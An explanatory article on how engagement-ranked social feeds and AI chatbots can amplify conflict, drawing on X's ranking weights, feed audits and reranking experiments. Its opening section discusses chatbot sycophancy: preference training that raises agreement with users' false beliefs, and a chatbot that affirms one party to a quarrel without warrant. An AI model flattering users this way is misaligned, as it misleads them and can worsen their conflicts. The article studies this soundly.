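# How recommender systems and AI chatbots can amplify conflict between people

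## What amplification and feedback mean in a conflict

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees, and in what order, based largely on what that person and others have clicked, liked or answered. An AI chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, and bases each reply on what the user has typed. The output of both systems depends on what the user does or writes, and if the user is angry, it may increase or reduce that anger. Researchers have studied this in hostility between political parties and in private disputes between partners, friends and relatives.

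Amplification means that a system makes some kind of content or attitude more common or stronger than it would be under a stated alternative, such as a chronological feed or no chatbot.

### One quarrel, two systems

Marta lent her friend Joel $600 in January, and by September he has paid none of it back. She remembers him promising to repay it by March, but he remembers her telling him to pay when he could. After a sharp exchange of texts, Marta posts about the dispute on a social network with a ranked feed, without naming Joel. That evening Joel describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether he is in the wrong.

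The reach of Marta's post depends on engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, like, share or linger. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version. When someone opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts that person follows. A simple model narrows these down, and a larger neural network then estimates how likely the person is to like, repost, reply to or otherwise engage with each remaining post. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. In that version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. X's documentation for its newer code (X, 2026) describes the same kind of weighted sum. The newer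 model bases its predictions on the reader's history of likes, replies and shares. Predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower a post's score.

Suppose the system predicts that a reader has a 10% chance of replying to Marta's post and a 5% chance of liking it. For another friend's holiday photo, it predicts a 2% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. Under the 2023 weights, Marta's post scores about 1.38 and the photo 0.47, so Marta's post ranks higher even though the reader is far more likely to like the photo. Li and Gao report that in August 2026 X published new weights that cut the weight of a reply to 5. With a like still at 0.5, the scores would be about 0.53 and 0.30, so Marta's post would still rank higher, but by a smaller margin. The formula does not include anger, so hostile posts gain from it only if they draw the reactions it counts. Audits of X's feed have found that emotionally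 charged and toxic posts do gain.

Joel's chatbot got its habits in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The company starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own responses, various reward signals score them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Preference training is the part of this process that adjusts the model toward answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard method mathematically. In that method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the most common form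 of reward model, people would prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. Training then pushes the chatbot toward high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from.

People who compare answers may prefer the one that agrees with the user, and a reward model trained on their choices then learns this preference. Shapira and colleagues prove that light training on the reward model's scores increases agreement with a user's false belief if, among the answers the starting model would give, agreeing ones score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on the starting model, because if it almost never agrees with the false belief, there are few agreeing answers for training to favour.

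None of this training happens while Joel types. The text the model works from changes during the chat. It normally contains the conversation so far, including his account of the loan, his adjectives, and the chatbot's earlier replies. Marta's account is missing unless Joel supplies it. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, described users as giving the AI "a small snapshot of what's going on with them".

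Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Joel's case fits a narrower term, social sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines as unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. It can occur even when the chatbot contradicts a claim the user makes. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", which disagrees with the user's statement but still affirms what the user did.

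The feed changes how many people see Marta's words and other people's replies to them, but it doesn't write anything itself. The chatbot writes new sentences for Joel alone, which he can adopt as his own or paste into a text to Marta.

### Four outcomes

If the quarrel is worse a week later, that could mean at least four things, and studies of "conflict" or "polarization" often don't distinguish between them.

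People may have seen more hostile content. Marta's followers saw her post at the top of their feeds, and Marta saw many comments calling her friend a thief. Researchers can count hostile content in the feeds without asking anyone how they feel.

People may also have written more hostile words. In a dispute, much of this is defensive expression, wording that protects the speaker's standing by denying fault, justifying the act or attacking back. Joel might text that they never agreed on a date, that he had rent to pay, or that Marta has always been petty about money. Each of these texts can be defensive and still be at least partly true, because the term describes what the wording does for the speaker.

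Feelings toward the other side are a separate matter. In politics, dislike and distrust of the other side are usually called affective polarization. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reviews the American case. The most common measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* uses a typical version. Respondents rated three Republican and three Democratic politicians, with 50 meaning no particular feeling either way, and the researchers subtracted the average for the other party's politicians from the average for the respondent's own. Someone whose ratings average 70 for their own party's politicians and 20 for the other party's scores 50. This score covers only feelings about politicians, and a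 person can loathe the other party's candidates while getting on well with neighbours who vote for them. Other studies ask people how well traits such as honesty describe the other side, or how close a relationship they would accept with its members.

The fourth outcome is positions on issues. Ideological polarization is growing distance between groups' positions on issues such as taxes or immigration. Researchers have tracked it through legislators' votes and surveys. *The evolving study of political polarization* treats affective polarization as independent of that distance, so two parties can come to hate each other without changing their programmes. According to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, two-thirds of studies do not define the polarization they examine, and many do not specify which form they mean.

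In the loan quarrel, the nearest thing to an issue position is the judgment of who is right about the terms. Cheng and colleagues measured something close to this in their experiments by having participants rate how far they were "in the right". They also measured repair intentions, meaning stated willingness to apologize, improve the situation or change one's own behaviour. Repair intentions are separate from both feelings and positions. Joel could stay convinced that he owes nothing until spring and still decide to phone Marta because he misses her. He could also say he intends to phone her and then not do it, or phone her without paying the $600.

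A change in one outcome is weak evidence that the others have changed. Marta may read fifty angry comments and feel no colder toward Joel, or write a hostile post for her audience and regret it the next morning. Li and Gao, reviewing experiments on Facebook, cite one in which reducing like-minded content in the feed produced no measurable change in attitudes. In another experiment they cite, the news people saw in the feed affected their feelings about the other party.

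### One-way amplification and feedback loops

Suppose the ranked feed shows Marta's post to 4,000 people, where a chronological feed would have shown it to 1,000. Nobody replies angrily, Marta drops the subject, and the ranking of later posts is unaffected. This fourfold rise in exposure is one-way amplification. It can still do harm, because some of those 4,000 people may know Joel.

In a feedback loop, the system's output changes what users do, and what they do becomes the system's next input. Strangers take Marta's side, so she posts again, more harshly. The second post draws more replies, and the ranking system now has new data suggesting that people reply to her posts about Joel. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the same loop in recommenders generally, where the system determines what users see, users react, and their reactions become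 new training data.

Joel's feedback loop can complete within minutes. In his first message, he asks whether he was wrong. The chatbot praises his patience, he leaves the question out of his second message, and the chatbot bases its next reply on a conversation with less doubt in it. There is also a slower loop. If Joel clicks the thumbs-up button, the company may use his click to help train a later model, which will then reply to other people about their debts.

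One number describes the strength of such a loop. The loop gain, g, is the share of a change that returns as new input after one trip round. Let u be a push from outside the loop, say one extra hostile message that Marta sends after a bad day at work. With g at 0.5, the reactions to that message bring about half a message more, on average over many such quarrels. The half brings a quarter, the quarter an eighth, and the total is

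u + gu + g²u + g³u + … = u / (1 − g).

A gain of 0.5 doubles the original push, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1, every trip around the loop adds as much as the first push did. Above 1, every trip adds more than the one before, and the quarrel grows until something limits it. The gain is negative if the chatbot's replies lead Joel to write more gently than he otherwise would. With a gain of −0.5, one unit of hostility ends as two-thirds of a unit.

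These values are illustrative, not estimates for any feed or chatbot. Real gain would also vary from one trip to the next, as Marta's followers lose interest or Joel goes to bed. The formula still helps in interpreting experiments, because strong loops take more trips to approach their full effect. At a gain of 0.5, the total passes nine-tenths of its final value after three trips. At 0.9 it takes 21 trips, and a study that stopped after the first would record 1.9 of the eventual ten units. Small differences in gain also matter more near the top of the range, where going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from ten units to twenty. A small effect in a short experiment could therefore be the whole effect or the start of a much larger one, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

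Studies of how posts and videos spread use the same arithmetic. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) defines a branching factor as the expected number of events that one event directly triggers. When the events are reposts, this factor works like g. In *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), a study of online popularity, the branching factor can exceed 1 for a time, but not indefinitely, because people's attention runs out.

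Feedback can also run for a long time before it reaches a limit. De Pasquale and colleagues give a toy model in which a person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. The recommender shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each viewing moves the opinion a fixed fraction of the way toward the content. If that fraction is a tenth, two people who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten rounds, and they keep moving apart until they approach the ends of the scale. De Pasquale and colleagues assume in the model that people engage only with what they already agree with, but they point out that people also engage with content that enrages them. Marta's post, for example, would also get a lot of engagement from Joel's defenders.

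### More conflict than under what alternative?

Every claim of amplification is a comparison, and *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) points out how hard it is to say what the baseline should be. For feeds, researchers often compare groups of users or two feeds. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) defines amplification by comparing how many people lingered on a set of posts in a treatment group and in a control group a quarter its size. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares two feeds of the same account. Amplification can be negative, as it was for left-leaning content on the first day of that audit (−21.7%).

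The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which has biases of its own. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared people's chronological timelines with their ranked ones and found that news outlets dominated the chronological version far more, probably because they post so often. If Marta complained about Joel ten times a day, a chronological feed would favor her posts in the same way. "More hostile than a chronological feed" is therefore a definite finding, but it doesn't tell us how either feed compares with one built to calm people down, or with an evening offline.

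The choice of alternative matters even more for chatbots. Cheng and colleagues compared models' replies with human judgments to find out how often chatbots side with the user, and compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one to find out how this affects people. The second comparison shows what difference the agreement makes, but not whether Joel would have been better off with no chatbot, since he might then have asked his brother, who has never liked Marta. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of chats with the company's own model, acknowledges that transcripts of real conversations cannot show whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

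## How engagement ranking selects hostile posts

The boost a hostile post gets from engagement ranking depends on the ranking's weights and on how readers react. X has published its weights, and researchers have audited real feeds to find out whether ranked feeds contain angrier posts than unranked ones.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a single request through the code that X published in August 2026. When a reader opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts she follows, and a retrieval model picks others based on her past behaviour. A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate, including the chance that she will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The system uses the weighted sum of these predictions to select 50 posts, and 35 of them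 reach the feed after some final checks.

Written as a formula, the score of post p for reader u is

S(u, p) = w₁P₁(u, p) + w₂P₂(u, p) + … + wₙPₙ(u, p)

Here P₁ is the predicted probability that reader u takes the first action on post p, such as replying, and w₁ is the weight X has given that action. A few terms use a predicted amount, such as the seconds she will spend on the post, instead of a probability.

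Social Media Today lists the main weights from August 2026, which a Business Insider reporter read in X's source code. Copying a post's link counts about 20, a reply 5, a follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A block counts −31, a tap on "not interested" −43, a mute −59 and a report −234. JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one reader will take that action, and that reports are so rare that they need a large weight to matter at all. People who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were therefore wrong.

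Suppose Marta has drafted two posts. One says that people who don't repay their friends are thieves. The other asks how to bring up money without losing a friend. Priya follows Marta, but Marta doesn't follow her back. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are X's from August 2026.

| Priya's reaction | Weight | Angry post: chance | Points | Calm post: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
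| Reply | 5 | 8% | 0.400 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 30% | 0.150 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.2% | −0.086 | 0.02% | −0.009 |
| Total | | | 0.334 | | 0.241 |

The angry post ranks higher, although Priya is far more likely to like the calm one and would say she preferred it if someone asked. The score has no term for that stated preference. The closest term is her chance of tapping "not interested", which strongly affects the score. If that chance rose from 0.2% to about 0.42% for the angry post, the two posts would tie. But if Priya tends to argue with posts that annoy her and seldom dismisses them, her annoyance raises the angry post's score.

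The predictions also differ from reader to reader, so people who would probably respond to the angry post with hostility are likely to see it, while those who would probably report it are unlikely to.

The system then adjusts the sum in several ways. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score, so a stranger's hostile post needs a third more points to rank as high as one from an account the reader follows. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Ten complaints a day from Marta would therefore limit each other's reach.

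X made another adjustment after noticing a problem with ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing these posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him describing the remedy, a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. He said it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude but gave no data. According to JOPR, the boost in the published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the reader and author follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight 20, or four times the usual figure.

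This may well push strangers' political bait down the feed. But among friends, the boost raises the score of a post that invites a fight more than that of a post that invites a like. If Marta followed Priya back, the angry post would score 1.53 and the calm one 0.54, so the angry post's lead would grow from about 0.09 to about 0.99.

X keeps changing these numbers. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's reading of the newest code, reports that by December 2026 a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72. X had also added a check for labels on posts that push people to reply. According to its description, the ranking ignores predicted replies for posts with such a label, but Mick could not confirm that this was live because one switch is missing from the public code. Another rule, which X calls "negativity", would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew many reposts relative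 to likes, but X had left it off.

Nobody outside X can check that the live service runs the published code, as several readers objected in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Researchers also can't tell from the code how often angry posts outrank others, because that depends on what people do, so they have to look at feeds.

### The 2023 audit of Twitter

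In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one. They had 806 Twitter users in the United States install a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They published the final results in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

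Participants then judged all of these tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the ideological leaning, said whether the author expressed hostility toward a political out-group (the opposing side), and reported whether they felt better or worse about each side after reading it.

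The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations. One standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological timelines.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
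| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings toward their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings toward their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Ranking increased anger the most. Among political tweets, authors in the ranked timeline were angrier by three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large difference given that only the selection of tweets changed. Readers also felt angrier, by about half as much. The effect on their feelings toward the other side was smaller still. Readers reported those feelings right after each tweet, so the result doesn't show whether they lasted until the next day.

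Readers reported more of all four emotions after seeing the ranked tweets, including happiness (+0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked emotion in general, and especially anger.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to what users want. Overall, people liked the ranked selection very slightly better. But they liked its political posts less, even though Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer.

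Readers might have seen hostility in tweets simply because they disagreed with them. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, a large language model, answer the same questions about the tweets, and its answers showed the same pattern. The sample is a more serious limitation. Participants were younger than American Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%), and all had agreed to install tracking software.

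The comparison also changes both the pool of posts and their order. A chronological timeline contains only posts from followed accounts, while the ranked one could include posts from strangers. Some of the extra anger may have come from the wider pool and some from the sorting. The finding still describes the feed as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weighted sum. The ranked feed had also already influenced the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

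### What people follow, like and reply to

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of the wider pool by looking only at posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used a browser extension to collect both the "Following" feed and the ranked "For You" feed of each person, then examined which posts from followed accounts the ranking promoted and whether those posts expressed the values the person claimed to hold.

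The researchers took their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes 19, including caring, tradition, achievement and dominance. Participants reported how much each value mattered to them, and a language model trained on human judgments labelled the values in the posts. For each person, the researchers then compared the ordering of the 19 values by personal importance with their ordering by prominence in the feed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

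People follow accounts that broadly share their values. The average correlation between their own values and those accounts' posts was 0.30, but it was −0.15 between their own values and the values the ranking promoted from among the same posts. The ranking favoured posts about tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability. The correlation with the promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats, at about −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

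To explain this, the researchers examined what participants did during the next 24 hours. In both parties, people tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had little correlation with values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). They made up only 6.8% of these reactions, but X's formula gives them far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and that the system responds to those replies by showing them more such posts.

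This fits Bier's account of the reply predictor, but the evidence for it is limited. The analysis of participants' own reactions covers 961 labelled events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, the key contrast is based on about 65 replies. The researchers cite a reply weight of up to 27 times that of a like. This matches the weights Twitter published in 2023 (13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like), more than a year before the researchers collected these feeds. The study is observational, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media that the party gap might instead reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts on X, or a difference in how partisans react.

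A post can conflict with a reader's values without being hostile. For example, a calm post in praise of tradition counts as misaligned for someone who ranks tradition last. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a summary for the public, goes further than the paper by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper's data, likes and reposts made up the great majority of reactions, and they went to posts that matched people's values. The study's narrower contribution is to locate the gap between what people follow and what the ranking promotes, and to identify replies as a plausible cause.

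### Does the ranking only reflect what users do?

Defenders of engagement ranking can say that it gives people what they choose. Economists call clicks, replies and time spent revealed preferences, and survey answers stated preferences. They often trust revealed preferences more, because survey answers commit people to nothing and people like to look good. A participant who tells a researcher that she doesn't want angry political posts, then spends an hour on them, may be describing the person she would like to be.

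Studies have found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Milli and colleagues recall the common earlier theory that YouTube's recommendations pulled viewers toward these channels. Many studies of anger on social media have the same weakness as that theory, since angry posts may get more engagement simply because people follow angry accounts.

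The two audits largely rebut that version of the defence, because they compare the ranked feed with what people had chosen to follow. They don't rule out a subtler version, in which a reader wants the angriest posts from the accounts she follows but has no button for saying so, and the ranking would benefit her by showing them. The survey answers are evidence against this for politics, where people wanted the ranked tweets less than the chronological ones.

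More basically, users' behaviour doesn't determine a ranking until someone has chosen the weights. In the example above, Priya's habits stay the same, but the angry post ranks higher with a reply weight of 5 and the calm one ranks higher with a weight below about 3.5. X lowered that weight from 13.5 to 5 between its 2023 and 2026 releases, and neither number is a fact about users. If Bier is right that one change to the reply predictor removed most of the ragebait, most of it depended on a setting the company could change in a month.

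Before it became X, Twitter ranked tweets partly by factors unrelated to readers' reactions. The code it released in March 2023 multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four, so a subscriber's tweet started with a higher score than an identical tweet from someone who didn't pay. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warns in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that this doesn't necessarily mean two to four times the reach, because a score affects reach only through a complicated series of user reactions.

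Twitter's 2021 study of political amplification found that the ranked timeline amplified conservative content, as Epstein and colleagues note. This finding alone doesn't show whether the ranking was biased or people responded differently to the two sides. It also doesn't show that the ranking favored hostility, since a politician can gain visibility without being hostile. But it does show that the ranked timeline gave some accounts an advantage beyond the followers they already had.

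The defence is partly right. Users supply the reactions, and a platform whose users never replied in anger would have little angry material to promote, but the company decides how much each reaction counts in the ranking.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If the problem is that replies are a poor measure of what people want to see, the obvious remedy is to ask them. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they had already collected. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then built a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

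Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new timeline contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility toward political out-groups. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents, which removed their attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings toward the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and the engagement-based one. When people reflect on what they want, many apparently still want to see the other side insulted. In Marta's case, a follower who sides with her would no longer see the comments defending Joel but would still see the ones calling him a thief.

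This might be specific to politics. The audit discusses work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that using stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group when the groups were racial or religious. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be a more deliberate preference.

Platforms get far less data from asking users what they want than from tracking clicks, because most people never fill in a survey or tap "not interested". Companies that depend on advertising also have reason to fear that people would approve of a feed built on their answers but use it less. The evidence on this is mixed. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first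 kind and enjoyed it more, but after the second kind they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A platform that measures success by this week's clicks would therefore pick the first kind, while one that cares about next year's subscriptions might not.

Another approach is to ask people about their values once instead of having them rate every post. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system on Schwartz's 19 values. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the user decides how much the feed should raise or lower posts that express each value. The system combines these labels and weights into a score for each post. X also computes a weighted score, but it uses the company's weights and predictions of how the user will react to the post.

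Researchers tested feeds ranked by participants' values in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, using posts from the participants' own X feeds. In the first, a questionnaire determined the weight given to each value. In the second, participants set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Everyone then saw the value-ranked feed beside the original, without labels, and tried to tell which was which. They were correct 72.6% of the time when the feed was ranked by one value and 61.5% when it was ranked by several, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

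Ranking posts by users' values produced an order almost unrelated to the original one. Across 188 feeds, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, which means that, leaving ties aside, the two orders agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiments tested whether people could recognize their values in the feed, not whether the value-ranked feeds were less hostile. A user could give more weight to dominance and less to caring.

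Epstein, who worked on both studies of values, told 404 Media that feeds of this kind could produce "value echo chambers". The stated-preference timeline had already moved in that direction, and Milli and colleagues tried a small fix. Many tweets tied on the three-point scale, so they broke ties in favor of tweets without out-group hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced the amplification of hostile tweets without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The test was a simulation with about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. A platform with thousands of candidates would have many more civil posts from the other side to choose from.

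## What a changed feed does to users' feelings and opinions

To test whether angry posts in a feed make its readers more hostile, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen people and survey them afterwards. They have done this on X, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, and on an imitation of YouTube, and the results seem to conflict.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed what 1,256 Democrats and Republicans saw on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The researchers worked without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed before it appeared on the screen. A large language model then checked each political post for eight attitudes, including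 animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and gave the post one point for each attitude it expressed. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* describes two parallel experiments. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed nothing, partly because of concerns about censorship. In the other, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. After three days with no changes, each treatment ran for seven days. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment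 and rose by 23% in the second.

The table shows differences from each experiment's control group on 0-to-100 scales, with 95% confidence intervals for the thermometer ratings. Participants gave some ratings in short surveys inside the feed and others the day after the experiment.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
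| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The intervals for the day after almost reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect from the extension on their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey, which asked about emotions over the previous week. The changes in feelings toward the other party therefore outlasted the changes in anger by at least a day.

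Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts of about two points with three or more years of national change. The gap between Americans' feelings toward their own party and the other one has grown by roughly 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. For one person, a two-point shift is the difference between rating the other party at 20 and rating it at 22. The comparison with national change only gives a sense of scale. It doesn't mean that X caused the national trend, which began long before social media, or that a week of gentler posts undid the causes of three years' growth. The effect also can't keep adding up at that rate, since 52 such weeks would come to about 110 points on a 100-point scale.

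The changes in engagement were too small for the researchers to distinguish from chance. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and people who saw more liked 5.46%, against 4.48%. Reposts followed the same pattern. Differences of this size would matter to a platform if they were real, but the experiment was too small to show whether they were. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but among political posts, hostile ones got no more engagement than moderate ones, so ranking by engagement could have increased hostility in this sample just by favouring political posts.

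A week on one platform is too short to show whether such effects last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of extension on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, with 9,386 people, for up to six months around the same election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced them with political posts likely to interest both parties, and a fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

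On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own, which narrowed the gap between their thermometer ratings of the two by about 1.5 points. Only the ranking that moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) had statistically significant effects individually. Moving constructive posts up alone had no significant effect, but Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish this ranking from the one that also moved hostile posts down. They also found no change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence.

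The participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new feeds, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. They spent about 20 seconds a day more on X, 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. The extension worked only on computers, so their phones still showed the usual feeds, which probably weakened the effects. The new rankings were still running when people answered the surveys, so the experiment shows that a small effect can last through months of treatment, but not whether it would continue afterward.

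### Switching the algorithm on and off

Platforms sometimes let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, though they don't usually offer a less hostile feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of that choice in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% the chronological one. Because the researchers assigned feeds at random within both groups, they could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

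Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (42.5% against 37.8%), 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2% against 19.6%), and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

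The ranked feed changed what people thought about Trump's legal troubles, but it did not measurably change their feelings about the parties. The researchers combined partisanship and affective polarization into one measure, and switching the algorithm on changed it by −0.004 standard deviations. The reported P value of 0.824 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03, so any effect was probably small.

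A shift to the right is ideological polarization only if it moves groups further apart. Most of this shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, which would widen the distance between the parties. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

Switching the algorithm off barely changed people's opinions. Among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, moving to the chronological one shifted the overall index of opinions by just 0.017 standard deviations to the right. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the shift would have been about −0.12. This group was three times as large as the one that started on the chronological feed, so a lack of participants can't explain the missing effect.

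The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. At the end of the study, about 12% of those who had switched it on followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was clearest for the accounts of conservative political activists. The chronological feeds of people who had switched would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had already chosen. Suppose Priya first followed Marta because the ranked feed showed her Marta's angry post about Joel. If Priya now moves to a chronological feed, she will still see Marta's next complaint.

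This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect from two different groups. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the sample to even out such differences, but people who reject X's default may also differ in ways no survey recorded, such as wanting more control. Many had probably used the ranked feed before leaving it, so switching it on was not their first exposure.

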